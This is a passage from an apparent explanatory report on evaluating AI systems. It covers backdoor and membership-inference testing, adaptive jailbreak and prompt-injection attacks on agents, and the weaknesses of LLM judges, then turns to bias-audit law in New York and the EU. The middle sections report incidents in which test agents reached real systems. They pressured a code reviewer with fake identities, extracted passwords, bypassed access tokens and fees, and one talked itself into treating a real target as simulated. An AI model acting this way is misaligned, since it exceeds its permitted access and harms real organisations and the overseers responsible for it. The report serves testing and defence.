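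Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get the protection these proofs describe. If training can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them. An attacker can't use this method to plant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

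But the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, which a tester scanning an unfamiliar model doesn't have. Kaneko says reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have some triggers. Before then, a buyer who doesn't trust the developer can't rely on a clean scan alone.

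### Whether a record was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This could reveal a patient's diagnosis if, for example, a hospital had trained the model only on patients with HIV.

The attack works because models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. The tester checks whether the model's confidence separates records that were in the training data (members) from similar records that were not. In a stronger test called LiRA, the tester trains many reference models, some with a given record and some without it, and checks which group the audited model resembles more. Both tests require the model's output probabilities and a reliable list of members. LiRA also requires enough data and computing power to train similar models. Testers usually need the developer's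 cooperation to meet these requirements.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk. Consider two attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

- One flags 600 members and 400 non-members. It is right about 60% of the records, but 40% of its flags are wrong, so nobody can be sure about any one person.
- The other flags 20 members and 1 non-member, and guesses at random about everyone else. Its overall accuracy is barely above 50%, but about 95% of its flags are right.

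The second attack is worse for the 20 people it exposes, so testers report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

These rates also set a minimum for the privacy loss, in the sense used in differential privacy. This is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Being flagged as a member is one such result, so for any attack

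TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR, which gives ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR).

If an attack detects 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε must be at least ln(0.02 / 0.001) = ln(20), or about 3. The model may then be 20 times as likely to produce a telltale result if a person's record was in the training data. Many practical systems use a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a small extra probability δ, so testers subtract δ from the true-positive rate before dividing.

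Sampling error can weaken this conclusion considerably. Suppose the tester observes these rates, with 200 of 10,000 members and 10 of 10,000 non-members flagged. The tester treats the records as independent and uses the low end of the 95% interval for the first rate and the high end for the second. This shows only that ε is at least about 2.2. With 20 of 1,000 members and 1 of 1,000 non-members flagged, the lower bound falls to 0.8.

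The false-positive rate also limits how large an ε an attack can prove. At 5%, even an attack that caught every member could not prove an ε above ln(1 / 0.05), again about 3.

A test like this can prove that a system leaks, but not that it is private. If the attack does no better than chance, the minimum it establishes for ε is zero, which is consistent with any true value. An upper limit has to come from a proof about the training method, for example a method that adds a controlled amount of noise. The test can also check that proof. If a developer claims that ε is 1 and the test shows it is at least 2.2, either the proof or the software is wrong.

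### The dispute over large language models

Researchers disagree about whether membership inference works on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) addressed this question. Later that year, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues wrote in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that recent research had largely concluded that existing methods did not work, and that apparent successes usually came from badly designed tests.

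WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members of the training data and articles from after January 2023 as non-members, so a method can separate them by spotting recent names and events. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that a test that never queried the model identified 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far better than the best attack proposed on that benchmark. Common methods performed worse when members and non-members came from the same distribution.

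Developers can avoid this mistake by setting aside a random part of the data before training, but outsiders need models whose training data is public. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compares 15 methods on the open OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion weights. It matches texts that were in the training data with texts that were not, based on quality, date and wording. It also includes a second, unmatched version to show how much a mismatch affects the results.

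Weak methods may also have made language models look safer than they are. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov, Cooper and others (2025) ran LiRA on models with up to 1 billion weights. The attack succeeded, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. This clearly shows some leakage, though an AUC doesn't show how many people an attacker could identify with confidence.

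Puerto and colleagues argue that membership inference works when the tester combines many documents. If documents in the training data score on average only 0.2 standard deviations higher than other documents, testing one document gives an AUC of about 0.56, little better than guessing. Averaging over 100 documents from the same source raises the AUC to about 0.92 if the scores are independent. This could help a publisher show that a developer had used its archive, but it doesn't help much with one patient's record.

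The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. Current tests can sometimes detect that a large collection was in the training data, but they are much less reliable for a single document. Researchers also still disagree about which measure to use, as the title of *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) shows. For a regulator, a failed attack on a large language model is weak evidence of privacy, especially if the tester didn't train any reference models.

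### Copying a model

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to build a copy, which may expose trade secrets or let the attacker practice other attacks. To test for this, testers build a copy using a fixed number of queries and measure how often it agrees with the original on new inputs.

Simple models can be very easy to copy. If a credit model adds up three weighted features and a constant, and returns exact scores, an attacker can work out the weights and the constant with four well-chosen queries. Returning only approvals and rejections slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

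Like accuracy, agreement can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. The tester should therefore report it separately for approvals and rejections, along with the number of queries. A failed attempt with 1,000 queries shows only that one method failed within that limit. It therefore supports a cap on queries only if the provider can stop an attacker from exceeding the cap by opening several accounts.

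## Red-teaming language models and agents

Red-teaming a language model is harder to standardise than attacking an image classifier. The attacker can write anything, so no simple limit, such as a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel, separates permitted attacks from forbidden ones. The tester also often has no single right answer to compare the output with. The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure, how many attempts the attacker gets and who judges them.

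Most tests cover one of two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer forbids. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. A model should usually refuse a jailbreak, but an agent that encounters injected instructions should ignore them and finish the user's task.

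### The procedure

Suppose an employer uses an agent that reads résumés, looks up applicants in a database and sends emails. A red team could test it in five steps.

1. Define the forbidden outcomes. Testers will disagree about what "unsafe behaviour" means, but they can check the mail log to see whether the agent sent one applicant's records to another.
2. Write down the threat model and the attacker's budget. Here the attacker is an applicant who controls only a résumé. The budget covers the number of attempts at each outcome, the computing time or hours of human work, and whether the attacker sees the agent's response before trying again. An attacker who poisons the training data needs a separate test.
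3. Run the attempts on a copy of the system with invented applicants, and log every input, output and action.
4. Judge whether each attempt produced a forbidden outcome.
5. Report how many outcomes the attacker reached, together with the budget, the judge's error rates and how well the agent did its ordinary work.

An agent that refused every task would leak nothing, so the attack success rate alone can make a useless agent look secure. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports three figures: the share of attacks that succeed, the share of user tasks the agent completes under attack, and the share it completes without an attack.

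Testers also need to define success carefully. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of success for attacks on web-browsing agents in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. The agent may open the attacker's page, interact with it, or do what the attacker ultimately wanted, such as downloading a file. Two testers could report very different success rates from the same runs if one counted the first level and the other counted the third.

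### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

A static test sends the system a fixed list of known attacks. It takes little effort to run, every tester can use the same list, and it can show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. But developers can fit a defence to the list, and real attackers can reword an attack until it works. Researchers had already seen many classifier defences fail once testers adapted their attacks to them.

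In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The attacks used existing ideas, tuned to each defence. An attack program generates some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the responses and uses the texts that scored best to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues built three automated versions and ran a competition with more than 500 people.

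All four types of defence failed:

- Some defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against two of these as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time.
- Others train the model on examples of attacks. Static attacks succeeded against one of these defences, MetaSecAlign, 2% of the time, and adaptive attacks 96% of the time.
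- Detectors screen the text separately. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.
- The last type relies on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden request and compares its actions. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

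Nasr and colleagues obtained these figures using a strong attacker. They assumed plenty of computing power, and in the tests against detectors, the attack program received the detector's confidence score after each try, which an ordinary job applicant would not get. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so their results can't rank the defences. The results do show that the near-zero rates measured resistance only to particular lists of attacks.

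On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The humans had an advantage because hundreds of them were trying, but real systems also face many attackers at once. A tester who relies only on automated attacks will probably miss some weaknesses.

### How strong the adaptive attack is

Readers can't infer much about how hard a tester tried from the word "adaptive". He et al. retested seven of the same 12 defences with six adaptive attacks. Taking the most successful attack against each defence on one small open-weight model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 50% of the time, compared with 71%, 95% and 96% in the earlier study. The two teams used different models, attack programs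 and test cases, so nobody can tell from the published rates which of these explains the gap.

Some of the rise from 21.7% to 41.8% may come from the choice of test cases rather than from the attacks. To save computing time, He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. The static attacks might also have succeeded more often on those 40 than on the full set.

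Their own defence did much better. It trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's task, rather than whether a text looks like an attack. Each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded in less than 10% of its 40 cases, or at most three times. Three successes out of 40 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 20%. The developers also ran the attacks themselves, so an outside team should attack the defence before anyone relies on the result.

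The length of a test can matter as much as the method. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secret codes in a model's hidden instructions and had an attack program make ten attempts per round to extract them. After 25 rounds, none of the defences had leaked all three codes. The attack program then broke a set of input filters in round 39, a list of rules telling the model to keep the codes secret in round 49, and the two strongest prompt-based defences in rounds 247 and 277.

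The attack program typically made almost no progress for a long time and then obtained nearly everything in a single round. A tester who sees only small leaks in a short test therefore can't assume that later leaks will also be small.

Other systems take far less effort to attack. Zhang and colleagues gave their attack program at most ten rounds of feedback on each web page, and it made agents complete the attacker's final goal in about 92% of cases. That figure is an average over 10 defence set-ups for agents given only screenshots and 11 for agents also given the page's code. Attacks that worked on one agent also worked on others without further tuning, so an attacker could develop them on a different agent without querying the target.

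### Controls outside the model

All of these defences rely on a model, or a detector built from one, to recognise an attack. Another approach uses ordinary code to limit what can happen if the model is fooled.

The simplest version checks the output. Deep and colleagues tested a filter that blocks any response containing text from the hidden instructions. It leaked nothing in six runs of 500 rounds each. They count this as 15,000 attacks, although ten attacks per round would make 30,000. Every defence without the filter eventually leaked something.

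The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program that counted leaks searched for exact text, just as the filter did. The filter would therefore have already blocked almost any response that the program could count. If the model had reworded a secret or spelled it out in code, the leak would have passed through the filter and gone uncounted. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, acknowledge this weakness. The filter's advantage is that an attacker's prompt can't override its rule. Exact matching works well for a password, which is useless unless exact, but less well for an applicant's medical history, which a model can leak in many different words.

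A second kind of control is possible with agents. Before an agent sends an email or changes a record, separate code checks the action against a fixed set of permissions. One such system, Progent, cut the attack success rate on a standard benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, according to its developers. Another, CaMeL, allowed no successful injections within its threat model, and its agent completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

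These results mostly come from static lists of attacks, the method that had made the 12 earlier defences look strong. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested Progent against an adaptive attack, one written specifically for it. Averaged over three runs, Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

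But an attacker who knows the defence can fall back on the ordinary attacks, so a good adaptive attack should succeed at least 4.2% of the time. A lower success rate suggests the attack was weak or chance played a part. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one hand-written template on one small model, and they say the result does not establish that such controls are harder to beat. It is still unknown whether these controls would withstand the kind of testing that broke the other defences.

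Even a perfect control on an agent's actions would not stop every attack. Most of the hidden text in the hireEZ résumés listed extra skills. An agent that treated this text as accurate would rank the applicant higher, and ranking applicants is something the employer permits it to do. An attacker may also misuse a permission the agent needs, such as sending emails to applicants.

### When success rates can be compared

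Buyers who want the safer of two models may look for the lower attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for this comparison. Both rates must describe the same quantity, and each test must measure that quantity accurately.

The first condition often fails because "success" usually refers to goals, not attempts. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each goal and counts the goal as reached when any attempt works, the rate will be much higher than with one attempt. With a 2% chance per attempt and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

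1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87.

The same model would score 2% in one report and 87% in another.

Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the 2% average is spread across goals. If attacks always succeed on two goals out of 100 and never on the other 98, the attacker reaches 2% of the goals, however many attempts they make. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success on half the goals and no chance on the rest, 100 attempts at each goal will reach about 49% of all the goals.

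Real results lie between these extremes. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's success rates for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the later rates would be 38% and 99%, so some targets were evidently much harder than others. Publishing rates for several attempt limits, as Anthropic did, lets readers compare models at the same limit.

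Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons of jailbreak methods that ignored differences in the number of attempts. In one, a new method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method got 392 responses to each harmful request and used the most promising one, while the older method got a single response. With a 1% chance of success per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries would be 98%.

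Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of that study. The new method varied the settings that control how random a model's responses are, and its developers had concluded that some settings made the model more vulnerable. In the repeat, they found that the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under most settings. More randomness raised the success rate for the best of 49 responses, because it gave more requests a small chance of success instead of none.

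Repeating a plain request sometimes works nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. In one study, a model received the same plain requests 50 times each, with a lot of randomness, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on that model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference may mean nothing. Testers who report a new attack should therefore include plain repetition, with the same number of tries, as a baseline.

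The requests used in a test can also be a poor measure of safety. In the same earlier study, the researchers reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities that OpenAI prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and judged that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case. They considered seven borderline and two harmless, so a model could be counted as failing for answering a harmless question.

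Differences in the attacker can also distort a comparison. Deep and colleagues tested three models without any added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model generated the attacks on itself, so the test can't show whether Claude was better at keeping secrets or worse at extracting them.

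### Mistakes by the judge

Testers often use a second language model as the judge, because people can't read tens of thousands of responses. Suppose the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 4% of failed ones. Attacks on one system truly succeed 5% of the time, and attacks on another 1% of the time. By the formula given earlier for a judge's errors, the measured rates will on average be

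0.90 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95 = 8.3%

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99 = 4.9%.

The first system is really five times as easy to attack, but it appears less than twice as easy.

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, reversing the formula recovers the true rate:

(measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the second system, this gives (0.0486 − 0.04) / 0.86, or 1%. But the correction magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 attempts, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from zero to about 2.5%, even if the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly. When successes are rare, having people check every response the judge flags, about 49 in 1,000 here, is better.

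False alarms distort results much more when the tester counts only the best of many attempts at each goal. A judge that mistakes 4% of failed attacks for successes will do so at least once in 100 failed attacks 98% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. A model that resisted every attack would then appear to fail on almost every goal.

A single correction for all systems may also be wrong, because judges make different mistakes about different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who found that two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful answers. They also cite evidence that some attacks make models produce nonsense that judges count as a success. Testers should therefore check a sample of responses by hand for each model and each type of attack, and report the judge's error rates separately.

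An attacker can also manipulate a judge directly. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 ways of making a judge give a bad answer a better score, on tasks such as translation, programming and mathematics. Several worked consistently across tasks and models. The results depended strongly on which model was the judge and how its instructions were worded, and reasoning models were not consistently harder to manipulate. A commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud platform resisted the standard attacks but gave inflated scores after the researchers optimised the text and added a long ending.

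Li and colleagues studied quality judges, so their results don't show how often safety judges are wrong. But the weakness matters in red-teaming, because an attack program that learns from the judge's scores may learn to fool the judge instead of the model under test. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. This check removes false alarms but doesn't find successful attacks that the judge missed.

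With agents, testers can often check what happened instead of judging whether a written answer is harmful. Zhang and colleagues used page addresses, the agent's actions and server logs to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A log can show whether the agent requested a file, for example, and a second tester will read it the same way.

### When two institutes test the same model

Two government AI institutes that test a model jointly have to agree on all of these choices, and also on how to test in each language. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time in both English and Swahili. The judge wrongly counts 4% of failed attacks as successes in each language, but it catches 90% of successful attacks in English and only 60% in Swahili. The measured success rates will be about 21% in English and 15% in Swahili. The institutes might conclude that the model is safer in Swahili when the judge is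 just missing more of the successful attacks. Translation can also change how harmful a request sounds, so fluent speakers need to check both the requests and a sample of the judge's verdicts.

The institutes can locate the source of a disagreement by exchanging their logs. If the rates agree once each institute has scored the other's responses, the judges caused the difference. If the rates still differ, the institutes should compare the requests, the number of attempts, the model's settings and the tools it could use. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such problems often cannot be corrected afterwards unless the testers recorded the experiment in great detail.

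Test set-ups can differ even within one institute. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding the intended limits. Another institute using a correct prompt might well have seen different behaviour.

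### When a test reaches real systems

In 10 of the 122 runs in the AISI exercise, an agent acted against real people or organisations. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

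Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs overall. The resulting 21% is not the model's general rate of such behaviour, because of the faulty prompts and because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so an ordinary confidence interval would be meaningless. This gives testers another reason to isolate runs from one another as well as from the outside world.

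On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic then began looking for similar incidents in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six, making up three incidents, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The tests were supposed to be offline.

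The prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside test company had left the connection open. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. One model stopped when it identified its target as real. Another continued, and a third reasoned its way back to the conclusion that everything was simulated. Telling an agent that it is in a simulation therefore isn't a safety measure, and can make matters worse if it is untrue.

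Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the review's first search had overlooked. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is a useful positive control, but four are too few to show how often the scan misses one.

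The same hazard exists in ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a fee or access token requirement to reach data, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier incidents.

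Even so, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The suspension lasts until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026). According to the summary, Anthropic also thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the tasks had stated the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits.

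Bias auditors face this risk too. A paired test of a hiring agent uses invented applicants, but an agent with a live connection could email a real former employer for a reference or submit a form in an invented person's name.

The safest way to test an agent is in a closed copy of everything it needs. Zhang and colleagues used imitation websites on their own machines, with fake passwords and harmless files. Before starting, testers should try to reach the internet from inside the test machine, since neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the connection was open. However, an imitation website can't reproduce everything an agent would meet online, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises the imitation.

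When a test needs the internet, testers can limit the agent to named addresses and monitor it during the run. AISI discovered its incident only because general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It now requires a reason for each grant of internet access and is building monitoring that can block an action during a run. Open access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic has built a similar control, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When a classifier detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier can miss attempts, so it also needs adaptive testing on a closed network.

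## Where test results fall short of legal requirements

Even when a test works as intended, a regulator may not be able to tell from the results whether a system meets the law. New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring tools, provides the most evidence of this. Its record goes back to July 2023.

### Few audits in public

Late that year, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The resulting study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

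A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because outsiders can't see how the employer uses its tool. A tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. For example, an employer that gives a résumé score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, needs an audit. Another employer using the same tool wouldn't need one if it gave the interview 40% and the score 30%, and never let the score overrule the other factors.

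The employer may instead use no such tool, may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the report somewhere hard to find. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation the study calls null compliance.

Some employers probably break the law because publishing a bad result can cost more than hiding it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to publish the audit. Published audits therefore likely show less bias than audits of all the tools in use would.

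### What the published audits contain

Even the published results are hard to interpret. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Employers and vendors had posted these audits in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. *Null Compliance* had found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386.

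Much of this difference comes from whether one counts ratios or audits. A full audit covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations of them, which makes 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of full audits would include at least one that did. An employer could therefore truthfully say that nearly all ratios pass, even though about half of audits contain a failure.

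Auditors also interpreted the city's formula differently. A ratio above 1 should be impossible, since the denominator is the highest rate of any group, yet 54% of the audits had one. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 80% of a group of 10 people and 50% of white applicants. If the auditor uses the small group as the comparison, the ratio for white applicants is 0.63. If the auditor considers that group too small and uses white applicants as the comparison, the ratio is 1 for white applicants and 1.6 for the small group.

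Missing data on race and sex is a bigger problem, and 83% of the audits lacked it for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues imagined that all x applicants with missing data belonged to one group. If the tool selected s of that group's n known members, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

In the running example, the tool selected 31% of the 100 people in group B and 45% of group A. Suppose another 50 applicants had not stated their group. If all 50 belonged to group B, its selection rate could be anywhere from 21%, if none of them were selected, to 54%, if all were. Its impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.46 to 1.20. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as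 the others, the share would be 28%.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city forbids auditors to guess missing data on race or sex, so applicants who don't state theirs are left out of the ratios. But some of the 16 people interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), who had all worked with the law, said that auditors still inferred race and sex from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half the applicants were male and half female, because the national population is split roughly that way. If the client then assigned applicants to each half at random, the impact ratio would be close to 1 no matter how biased the tool was.

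Auditors with too few real records may use test data, but the rules don't specify how to produce it. At least one audit used a random number generator to invent applicants' scores. About half of the random scores in every group will be above the overall median, so every ratio will again be close to 1, whether or not the tool is biased.

The rules also let auditors pool the records of several employers. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appear to include results from the same analyses. A job seeker often can't tell how many of the applicants in a report applied to the employer that posted it. This matters because employers set their own thresholds, so the same tool may exclude far more people from one group at one company than at another.

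For tools that give scores, the audit measure can miss a disparity in who is selected. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticise New York City's method of comparing how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 500 people apply from each of two groups and 250 in each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 75 of them come from the first group, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which sells audits, but readers can check this arithmetic for themselves.

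Companies sometimes made much broader claims than such data can support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not show how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor passed tools even when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

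### What the enforcers missed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published Audit Report 2024-N-6 on the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

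The 17 are potential violations, so some may turn out to be lawful. Even if only eight were real, the city would have caught at most one in eight. Regulators need repeatable methods as much as auditors do. In this case, two public bodies read the same documents and reached very different conclusions. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise the department lacked.

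*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, so its review could not find an employer that used a biased tool and published nothing.

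For such employers, the city relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, few rejected applicants would know that a tool had scored them or that the law covered it.

Sources also disagree about how far the department could have enforced the law without complaints. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely did this.

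The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, use the technology office's expertise and track whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the department can't tell from missing reports how common non-compliance is, and it had overlooked most of the apparent problems in the reports it did read.

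The city's capacity has grown since then. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025, and it is unclear whether the city has fined anyone under the hiring law since.

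Other places have not copied New York's audit requirement. Connecticut's new law draws on New York's but requires notices instead of audits from October 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, so employers still have a reason to test. Illinois's detailed draft rules on notices also don't require a formal bias audit. Notices are easier to enforce, but a notice that an employer uses a tool doesn't show whether the tool treats groups differently.

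### What Article 15 leaves undefined

The New York law specifies a calculation, but the results are still disputed. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act specifies no calculation for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and those terms cause difficulties even before testing starts.

Nolte and colleagues point out that lawyers and machine learning researchers use "robustness" differently. Researchers call resistance to deliberate attacks "adversarial robustness", but the Act treats it as cybersecurity and uses "robustness" for resistance to accidental causes of failure. If a hospital supplier reported its scanner's accuracy under attack as evidence of robustness, it would have tested for the wrong duty. The robustness duty covers changes such as a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images.

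The same input can fall under either the robustness duty or the cybersecurity duty. Suppose one applicant downloads a résumé template without noticing that it contains hidden keywords, and another adds the same keywords to cheat. The hiring tool receives identical text and makes the same mistake, but the first case is a robustness failure and the second a cybersecurity failure. A tester can cover both with one experiment, but if the provider's documentation assigns the duties to different teams, each may assume the other has run it.

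An older EU law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, adds to the confusion because its definition of a cyber threat covers accidents as well as attacks. A system certified under that law can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the certificate covers them. Under a literal reading of the AI Act, the certificate would not count towards the robustness requirement, even if the certifier had tested for accidents.

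Article 15 also doesn't explain how accuracy should factor into measuring robustness and cybersecurity. Suppose one image classifier falls from 95% accuracy to 65% under attack, and another falls from 75% to 60%. The first is more accurate under attack, but the second loses half as much accuracy. Either could count as more robust, so a provider could choose the measure that favours its product.

High-risk systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", and the Act defines neither word. If a hiring tool found 80% of qualified applicants last year and 76% this year, someone would have to decide whether that was consistent. With 200 qualified applicants each year, the 95% interval for the change is about 8 percentage points either way, so the provider couldn't tell whether the drop was due to chance. If the provider retrains the tool on the people it selected, its early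 mistakes can also shape what it later learns to look for.

The hardest phrase is "appropriate level". Tamponi and colleagues advise specifying what must be robust, and to what. This defines the experiment but not how good the result must be, which depends on how much harm a failure does and what it would cost to prevent.

### Turning a duty into a test

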